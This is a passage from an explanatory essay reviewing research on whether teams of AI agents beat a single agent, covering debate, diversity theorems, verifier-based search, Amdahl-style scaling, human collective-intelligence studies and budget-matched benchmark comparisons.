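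Debate did raise accuracy. On GSM-Hard, where a single agent was right about 10 per cent of the time, debating teams gained 16 percentage points. But self-correcting teams gained 18 points without reading anyone else's work. The placebo teams had almost the same variety of answers as the self-correcting ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the benefit usually credited to debate comes from looking at the problem again. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent.

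These ceilings measure how varied a team's answers are, so they are easy to over-interpret. On a question with four options, the measure cannot exceed 4 however many agents there are, so part of the ceiling on multiple-choice tests comes from the test. Agreement is also harmless when every agent is right. A Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning got 87 per cent of the MMLU questions right alone. Five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 agents, but they had few mistakes to correct. However, when Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at whether answers were correct instead of whether they differed, teams still had a firm ceiling on GSM-Hard in every condition.

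Most of the models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest open model had 32 billion, and its debating copies had even lower ceilings, at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0 on the three tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern in a limited check. This suggests that making models stronger won't by itself remove the correlation. But all the agents had the same role and answered short questions, so the results don't apply to a group that divides a long project among its members.

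### When diversity beats ability

When agents debated, mixing model families was the only change that raised the ceiling on all three tests. This fits a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, one solver improves a starting solution until it gets stuck, the next continues from there, and the group stops when no solver can improve the solution further.

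A weaker model can help a stronger one. Suppose there are four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the search is equally likely to start from any of them. Model A can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but gets stuck at 3. Model B can get from 3 to 4 but gets stuck at 1 and 2. Alone, A averages 3.75 points and B averages 2.75. Two copies of A still average 3.75 because both get stuck at 3, while A and B together always reach 4.

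Hong and Page proved a general version under several conditions. No solver can always find the best solution alone, and someone in the pool must be able to improve on every solution except the best. Both the pool and the group drawn from it must be very large. The pool's top performers are then all copies of the single best type and share the same blind spots, while a large random group almost certainly includes every type. Group size also matters in the example. If half the pool is A and half is B, two solvers picked at random average 3.63, which is worse than two copies of A, and three average 3.81.

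In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated and argued that the repaired version is close to obvious. If the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and the assumptions guarantee that somebody else can always help, a group that includes everyone must beat a group of identical solvers. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which randomly chosen groups narrowly beat groups of the best individuals. Thompson attributed this to the randomness of the selection rather than to diversity, and objected to drawing conclusions about human groups from it.

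In a reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer defends the original reading. Singer argues that the range of methods among a group's members helps it in the simulations, and that random selection is just one way to get that range. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim and colleagues changed the problem. Hong and Page had given every solution a random value, so a method that worked well on one problem was little use on another. When Grim and colleagues made the values of neighbouring solutions more alike, good methods carried over better, and groups of the best solvers often won.

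Thompson's objection has less force for AI than for people, because a group built from the best available model consists of copies, whereas the ten best human experts differ from one another. The copies don't behave identically, since a model picks its tokens partly at random, but Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest that they come close on short questions. The theorem still doesn't justify adding just any other model. A weaker model helps only if it can make progress where the stronger one gets stuck, which is less likely when the gap in ability is large.

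The theorem also assumes that everyone in the group recognises a better solution when they see it. Otherwise, A would have no reason to accept B's improvement over its own answer, and the group would have to go back to voting.

### Search with a verifier

A group with a reliable verifier needs only one correct attempt, even if that answer would lose a majority vote. By the earlier formula for k independent attempts with success rate p, 1 − (1 − p)^k, a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 100,000.

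Small improvements to the model can then have a large effect on the group. With 10,000 attempts:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Someone who tested only single attempts would probably see no successes in any of the first three rows. If p rises steadily from one model to the next, the group could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within two or three releases, and tests of single agents would give little warning.

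Independence matters here too. Suppose a model can solve only a tenth of the problems, and succeeds on those in one attempt in 1,000. Its average success rate across all the problems is again one in 10,000, but 10,000 attempts at each problem would now solve about 10 per cent of them rather than 63 per cent.

Real results look more like this second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) let a model try repeatedly to fix real software bugs and counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 27 attempts would have fixed 99 per cent. Some bugs were evidently much harder for the model than others, and many may have been out of its reach.

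The verifier must also be very reliable when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts will produce on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer has only about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Lean very rarely accepts a wrong proof. Software tests or a second language model accept wrong answers far more often, so running more agents produces more wrong answers that pass, along with more right ones.

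### Dividing the work

Agents can also split a task, and then the parts that nobody can split limit the gain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from N workers when a share f of the work can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task in which 80 per cent of the work can be done in parallel. Four processors finish it 2.5 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can finish it more than five times as fast. If only 5 per cent of the work is serial, the cap is 20 times.

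The law assumes that workers can coordinate for free. A later formula by the computer scientist Neil Gunther adds a cost for every pair of workers that must keep each other up to date. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a post on a personal blog, applies it to AI agents:

S = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ is the serial share of the work and κ is the cost of coordination per pair. When κ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The table uses a serial share of 5 per cent and, purely for illustration, a κ of 0.0001:

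| Agents | Speed-up with free coordination | Speed-up with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

Coordination between pairs of agents has no noticeable effect on a team of ten, but the best team size is about 100, and 10,000 agents, which form about 50 million pairs, would be slower than one. An orchestrator can avoid most of this coordination by having agents report to it instead of to each other, but it then has to read and combine their reports, which may itself become serial work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will stop assigning fixed roles to agents by hand and instead train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves, which could also lower κ. Nobody has established values of σ and κ for AI agents in general, and Lin and colleagues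 describe their own version of Amdahl's law for agents as a back-of-envelope guide.

Research rarely divides neatly into a serial part and a parallel part, since what to try next depends on earlier findings. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a project as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. Chai fitted the pattern of connections to two real searches in which AI systems looked for better ways to train models.

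Chai's averages imply roughly 3,000 units of total work, while the longest chain of steps takes about 94. Even with unlimited agents and no coordination overhead, the group could finish the whole network only about 30 times as fast as one agent. The best results also tend to come late in long chains. In the two real searches, the best recipe was 94 and 92 per cent of the way down. Extra agents can explore many more branches at once, but they can shorten the chain that leads to a particular discovery only by taking fewer wrong turns.

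### Paying for speed with tokens

Measurements can partly show how these effects balance in practice. In *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a group of agents as another way to use inference compute and compares it with letting one agent think for longer. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

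Ord describes the trade-off with an exponent, λ. Using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent 10^λ times as many tokens. Ord puts that multiple at three to five, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. To match one agent, a group of N agents needs N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens in total, but it finishes N^λ times as fast. A hundred agents would finish ten times as fast for ten times the tokens if λ is 0.5, and 25 times as fast for four times the tokens if λ is 0.7.

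Economists use a similar exponent for research teams, whose members partly duplicate each other's work. This exponent matters for forecasts of how fast AI could speed up its own development. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because a low value would make a runaway acceleration less likely.

If a λ of 0.5 held for very large groups, a job that took 10,000 agents four days would take one agent a little over a year. Under this power law, four agents work twice as fast as one, a hundred work ten times as fast, and the speedup keeps growing without limit. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup for four agents if a third of the task is serial, but it then limits any group to three times the speed of one agent. Results from small groups therefore can't establish which law holds for large ones.

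Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps much more with finishing work sooner than with solving harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop. The clearest exception is repeated search with a verifier, because a group can find answers that a single attempt almost never would. But one agent making the same attempts in sequence would also find them, given enough time. By Ord's figures, a user who can wait is better off with one agent.

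That may change when a task involves more text than one model can read at once, which is about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, an agent has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. In an online comment, Ord guesses that longer thinking then brings smaller gains, and that groups could become competitive at many millions of tokens. But ten agents that each produce 900,000 tokens of thought can't read all of one another's work, so they also have to rely on summaries.

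## Arguments from human organisations and their critics

Formulas for voting, searching and dividing work leave out most of what makes a university or a company effective. Researchers who expect groups of agents to become superintelligent therefore often argue from human organisations directly. The argument has four steps:

1. Human organisations achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone.
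2. They do so because their members divide the work, pool their knowledge and check one another, and AI agents could do the same.
3. Developers can copy AI agents, run them faster than people think, and let them share information cheaply.
4. A large, well-organised group of agents, each about as capable as a person, would therefore outperform any human organisation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes minds much faster than human ones, minds of higher quality, and collectives of many smaller minds. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems that split into parts that members can solve and check separately. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the Comprehensive AI Services model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent abilities are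 more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from one all-purpose agent.

Nearly everyone accepts that organisations outperform individuals. The dispute is over whether the causes of their success also apply to agents that may all be copies of one model.

### Central direction, agent economies and patchwork AGI

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, along with scaling up AGI, new kinds of AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. They borrow the philosophical idea of a group agent, an organisation whose aims and beliefs can differ from those of its members, and give a fully automated corporation as an example. Such a corporation might solve problems beyond any single AGI, just as a research institute can take on a problem that spans too many fields for any one scholar.

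A lead agent could direct the group from the centre. Human organisations often need several layers of managers because each person can talk to only so many others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, which would remove much of the bureaucracy. But the executive would also have to read the replies. If 10,000 agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the total would be 10 million tokens, about ten times what GPT-5.6 Sol can read at once. Copies of the executive could share the reading, but they would then have to coordinate with one another, much as middle managers do.

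The group could instead work as an economy, in which agents buy and sell services, and prices and auctions direct each task to a suitable agent. As in a financial market, no participant would need to understand the whole system. Genewein and colleagues don't predict that either form will prevail, and think it is more useful to ask which form arises in which situation.

They also describe how such a group might keep growing. Specialists need fewer resources for the same work, so the group can use what it saves to add more agents and narrower specialities. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather food.

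Genewein and colleagues think a collective might reach ASI even if no single AI ever got far past human level. Single AIs might stall near that level if learning mainly from human writing leaves them unable to form new basic concepts from raw data. A group of such AIs could still far exceed human organisations at work that uses existing concepts. But adding members wouldn't help the group form new concepts if no member had any chance of forming one.

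Tomašev and colleagues address an earlier stage in their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They propose that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If agents have different gaps in ability, a network that sends each task to an agent that can do it could cover the full range of human skills.

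They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. None of the four could produce the report alone. But these agents differ mostly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do every step. The hypothesis depends on agents having different skills even when they have the same tools.

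Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect varied agents. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers tune models for particular niches. Shared protocols then let agents find and hire one another. This plausibly explains why varied agents would exist, but it doesn't show that a network of cheap specialists would be more capable than the best general model.

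A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They think the change could be gradual, but that a better orchestrator could also cause it suddenly. In that case, a new ability would appear without a new model or any change in pretraining loss, so forecasts based on scaling laws would miss it.

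### Debate inside a single model

In the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly that intelligence has always been social, and that each earlier leap came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, yet the accounting system was in a practical sense more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results.

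Their main evidence about AI comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. They then used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. On the same problems, and allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include shifts in perspective.

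The judging model also estimated how many distinct voices each text contained. It matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time on transcripts of real debates with two speakers and the names removed, and 69 per cent of the time with four. A model's reasoning has no true number of speakers to check the estimates against, so those voices may be only a style of writing.

Kim and colleagues also intervened on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They found an internal feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and tested the model on 1,024 puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

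This is good evidence that the feature matters for such puzzles, but it's harder to say why. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work and retrace its steps more often. A statistical analysis attributed about a fifth of the gain to such habits, and the rest could come from the conversation itself or from something nobody measured. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, outperforming random features of other kinds by only about 4 percentage points.

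In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models by rewarding only correct answers in the right format, and the models' reasoning became more conversational. Models first trained on written conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

These results support the idea that argument improves reasoning, but they weaken the case for separate agents, because a single model can apparently generate the argument alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agent teams likewise gained about as much from rereading their own answers as from debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten debating copies of a small reasoning model raised accuracy on hard MMLU questions from 85 to 90 per cent, but used 14.6 times as many tokens as one copy.

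### The case for groups that think differently

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, doubt that a model arguing with itself is enough. If its training text has a gap, say about a particular chemical interaction, the critics it simulates will usually have the same gap. Singer and Garzino Demo want groups whose members fail in different ways. Singer had earlier defended Hong and Page's theorem on diverse problem solvers.

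They expect diverse groups to consider more hypotheses and avoid settling on one too early. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, partly because an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A diverse group can also include cautious and speculative members, whereas an individual finds it hard to be both.

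Singer and Garzino Demo describe several ways to make agents differ. The simplest is to increase the randomness with which copies choose their tokens. Prompts can also give copies different points of view, so that one analyses a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training models on different text or building them to different designs.

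They disagree with Kim and colleagues about how much variety one model can supply, but their own position is not entirely clear. They think prompting a model to play devil's advocate is not enough, yet they also say that copies prompted to take different perspectives can bring the benefits of diversity. Copies of the same model prompted to act as an economist and a political theorist would still share the gap in knowledge about the chemical interaction.

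They also argue that AI groups would avoid much of the difficulty that diversity causes, since models with different training don't develop personal tensions. That seems right about personal tensions, but AI groups would still have to do the work of exchanging and combining different views. The argument is also based on formal models and the history of science, not on tests of AI groups.

### What studies of human groups found

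If groups have an intelligence of their own, it should be measurable. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tried to measure it with 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then each played draughts against a computer.

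Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, while the next factor accounted for 18 per cent. IQ tests of individuals show a similar pattern. A group's c correlated with its result at draughts at 0.52, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, which could have been due to chance. A second study of 152 groups gave similar results, with an architectural design task in place of draughts.

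Across both studies, c had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Its correlation with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes was higher, at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have lower scores. The correlation between c and how unevenly members took turns speaking was −0.41, but only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded this.

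Other researchers have disputed almost every part of this. Crede and Howardson re-examined the evidence for a general factor in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). According to a reply by Woolley, Kim and Malone, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), Crede and Howardson consider that evidence insufficient. Bates and Gupta found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would make c little more than the members' own intelligence.

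Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task. This is half the correlation found in the draughts games, and it means c accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance instead of 27 per cent. Most of the studies had not controlled for members' intelligence. A later analysis of 1,356 groups by Riedl and colleagues supported a single factor. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it included only the research team's own studies and left out others, most of which had reached different conclusions.

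Rowe, Hattie and Munro also tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. Measures of individual and collective intelligence both predicted marks on group assignments, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47, but 29 groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Even if c is real, it bears only indirectly on AI. It shows that some groups are consistently better than others, not that groups outperform their best members. In the second study, 63 people did the design task alone, but Woolley and colleagues used their scores to test how well individual intelligence predicts success and didn't compare them with the groups' scores. The more useful lesson for AI is that able members don't guarantee an able group, so better models may not make better teams unless someone also improves how they work together. Small groups working in a laboratory for an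 afternoon are also very different from a research institute.

Records of published work cover larger teams and longer projects. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index, which for a paper is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

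where n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A value near 1 suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a value near −1 that it built on earlier work.

Small teams tended to have higher values. They drew on older and less popular ideas, while larger teams developed recent, popular ones. Most of the difference remained when the researchers compared the same people working in teams of different sizes. The finding is a reason for caution about simply making a team of agents larger. Evans also co-wrote the *Science* essay.

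Researchers were disputing this result too by October 2026. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes small teams' advantage largely to how the index works. Critics argue that D depends on the length of a paper's reference list. If each reference has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a later work that cites the paper, about 18 per cent of those later works will cite at least one reference from a list of 10, and about 64 per cent will cite at least one from a list of 50. The paper with the longer list would look less disruptive even if it had the same influence.

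In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that they find no such systematic dependence in the real data. They also say the critics' alternative measure wrongly counts work that develops existing ideas as disruptive. When they control for the length of the reference list, they still find that larger teams are more likely to produce strongly developmental work. Wu led the original study, so independent researchers still need to settle the question.

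Even if the original finding holds, both kinds of work are valuable, and the index doesn't measure whether ten people achieve more together than separately. The finding would support using many small, partly separate groups of agents rather than one large team. Singer and Garzino Demo propose something similar, an ecosystem in which one group of agents publishes a result and another tries to replicate it without seeing how the first group worked.

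### Whether copies behave like colleagues

Genewein and colleagues attribute human collective intelligence mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of a single brain, and specialisation, which produces gains that a uniform group can't achieve.

A company can put 10,000 years of work into a project only by employing many people, because nobody lives that long or can enlarge their brain. But an AI developer can give one model more time to think, or train a larger model. A company outperforming its best employee is therefore weak evidence that a group of agents would outperform one agent with the same total compute. Agents working in parallel can still finish a project sooner, as employees do.

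Specialisation carries over less easily from human organisations to groups of AI agents. Surgeons train for years, so few are also structural engineers, and a hospital that needs both kinds of knowledge must hire both people. A general-purpose model has learned a good deal of each subject, and telling one copy to act as a surgeon gives it no medical knowledge that the other copies lack. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, and that efficiency gains often come from parallel work. They leave open whether a uniform group, even one whose members have different prompts, can achieve more than its members would separately.

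Copies of a model can still gather different information as they work. An agent that has spent a day on one part of a large program has read details that the others haven't. Developers could also train a specialist through long simulated experience and then copy it as many times as they need, which is impossible with human specialists.

Identical agents also have advantages. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting goals, and Genewein and colleagues note that identical agents can share what they learn directly, as changes to their parameters. But direct sharing spreads errors as readily as discoveries, and identical agents may miss the same errors. If an accountant misreads a tax rule, a colleague who trained elsewhere may notice, but a copy of the accountant will probably misread it the same way. More similar agents are easier to coordinate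 but likely to be worse at catching one another's mistakes, which keeps the effective team size small.

### Collective stupidity

Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, criticises the *Science* essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme argues that groups can be stupid as well as intelligent, and cites the public debate about AI as a daily example. Perhaps, Holme suggests, collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge but is now roughly in balance with collective stupidity. If so, AI agents that learned from that knowledge might get little further. Holme thinks nobody yet knows which account is right.

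Singer and Garzino Demo regard groupthink as a fault in how groups are organised. They say science has learned to limit it by giving large rewards to dissenters who turn out to be right. Designers of AI groups could build in similar incentives. A group therefore need not be stupid, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to make a group of similar models disagree usefully.

Holme also cites the diminishing returns of academic science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Genewein and colleagues discuss an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They attribute the decline in output per researcher to problems getting harder once people have made the easy discoveries. On that reading, the chip industry kept up its pace by adding researchers.

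An AI workforce could grow much faster. An 18-fold increase over half a century is about 6 per cent a year, while Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute (a combination of more hardware and better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase in the number of artificial researchers would take little more than a year. If larger groups duplicated so much work that output rose only with the square root of their size, the same gain in output would need 324 times as many agents, or about two and a half years of growth. But if the agents' errors stayed equally correlated, the benefit of pooling their judgement would soon level off. More agents also would not shorten experiments that have to run in the physical world.

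Holme would prefer researchers to stop arguing from human society, but admits that the post does it too. AI agents need not resemble people, and commercial pressure may make them less humanlike over time. This objection applies to both sides, since neither human success nor human folly has to carry over to AI agents. Holme also distrusts predictions from people with a financial interest in them. The three essayists work with a Google research team, and Genewein's and Tomašev's reports come largely from Google DeepMind, but Singer and Garzino Demo are at the University of Pennsylvania.

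Collective stupidity is most dangerous where nobody can check a shared belief. A group can make many mistakes and still produce correct results if Lean checks its proofs. No such check exists when a group advises a government on economic policy, and its members' agreement could make a shared mistake look well tested.

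## Controlled comparisons of one agent with many

Since 2025, several research teams have given one AI agent the same resources as a whole group and compared the results. Some found that the group did far better and others that it did far worse, largely because the studies used different tasks and budgets.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair comparison gives the single agent as many tokens as the group, but many early studies let the group use more. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that this extra computation explains many of the gains researchers had credited to collaboration. Some studies also gave the group different prompts or tools, so nobody could tell what had caused the difference in performance.

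Researchers can define "the same budget" for one agent and a group in several ways. If ten agents each read a document of 20,000 tokens, the group reads 200,000 tokens and a single agent only 20,000. A researcher who counts only the tokens that models write while thinking could still call the two budgets equal, even though the group costs more to run. Other researchers match the price, or the number of hours that agents run. A group can outperform a single agent when budgets are matched by one of these measures but do worse when they are matched by another.

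Extra attempts also complicate the comparison. Eight agents that never exchange a message still have eight chances to find an answer, so a group may beat one agent even if communication doesn't help. A thorough test therefore also includes agents that work separately, with some method of choosing among their answers. Few studies have all of these controls.

### One agent against four kinds of team

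*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons of one agent with many. Its expanded version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

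The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which had up to four agents in the main experiments. Independent agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their outputs. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralised agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their agents could also message each other directly.

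| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
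| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The relative change ranged from a gain of 80.8 per cent on financial analysis to a loss of 70 per cent on planning. The average over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

The agents' records suggest that the difference depends on how naturally a task divides. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. A financial question divides more naturally. Team members could separately study news and regulation, the company's filings and its operations, while an agent working alone looked into each only briefly.

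Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to lose once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. On the command-line and software benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination involved only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points. The rule also failed on the office tasks, where one agent already solved 63 per cent and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The threshold comes from an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents in the researchers' regression. That interaction is no longer statistically significant when they allow for having only six benchmarks, so 45 per cent is at best a rule of thumb.

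The researchers report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They estimated from the tokens in agents' records how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. An orchestrator that checks work before combining it may well help, but the independent teams were also easy to beat, because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

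The regression has 20 parameters and predicts a configuration's score from the model, the task and the team. On configurations held back from the fit, its R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. A much simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full regression was better at ranking, picking the best way of organising agents for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations, against 20 per cent for random choice. Scores on a new benchmark were much harder to predict.

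The budgets are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues state that every system used the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per task, but also that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Those ratios match the ratios of reasoning turns, so they may describe turns rather than tokens. If the token total was fixed, a single agent had about 670 tokens for each of its seven turns, while a hybrid team had about 110 for each of its 44. Teams might do better with more tokens per turn.

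### What gets lost in messages

Tran and Kiela matched budgets more explicitly and offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. They studied multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Agents write M from C, so

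I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality of information theory. It follows that the best possible guess from C is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from M, because anyone who has C could write the messages and then guess exactly as the team would. Suppose an agent passes on the film director's name but leaves out the year of the film. If two directors share that name, the next agent can't tell which one to look up.

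The inequality is correct, but it applies to ideal reasoners. A hard mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, yet models still fail at the reasoning required. The inequality doesn't rule out that a team could do this reasoning better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela also point out that real models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so another agent's summary may be more useful than the full text.

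The study tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on two sets of multi-hop questions, capping total thinking at 100 to 10,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy for a single agent and three of the five team designs. In the sequential team, each agent did one step and passed on its result. In the ensemble, agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
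|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. From 500 to 2,000 tokens, the single agent had the best average, but by 10,000 debate and the ensemble had almost caught up. The sequential team stayed about four points behind. It is the system most like a single agent, because both work through the question one step at a time. The gap between them is therefore the clearest measure of how much passing messages lowers the score.

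The caps set a maximum amount of thinking, but the models could use less. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote 200 to 300 tokens of visible reasoning when working alone, and about twice that when working as a sequential team. The team scored lower despite writing more, which makes the single agent's result more convincing in this case.

Gemini answered 1,175 questions both as a single agent and as a team, and the two approaches failed in different ways. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. When only the team was right, it had usually considered more people and places. When only the single agent was right, the team had often drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases it had found the correct answer but left it out of its final response. Choosing the right answer whenever either approach produced it would have given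 a score of about 39 per cent, compared with 33 for the single agent and 29 for the team.

Tran and Kiela then corrupted the text given to the models. When they replaced 30 per cent of its tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the sequential team was clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on related topics. Teams may therefore help when the text is badly corrupted.

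### Revising one answer or starting several

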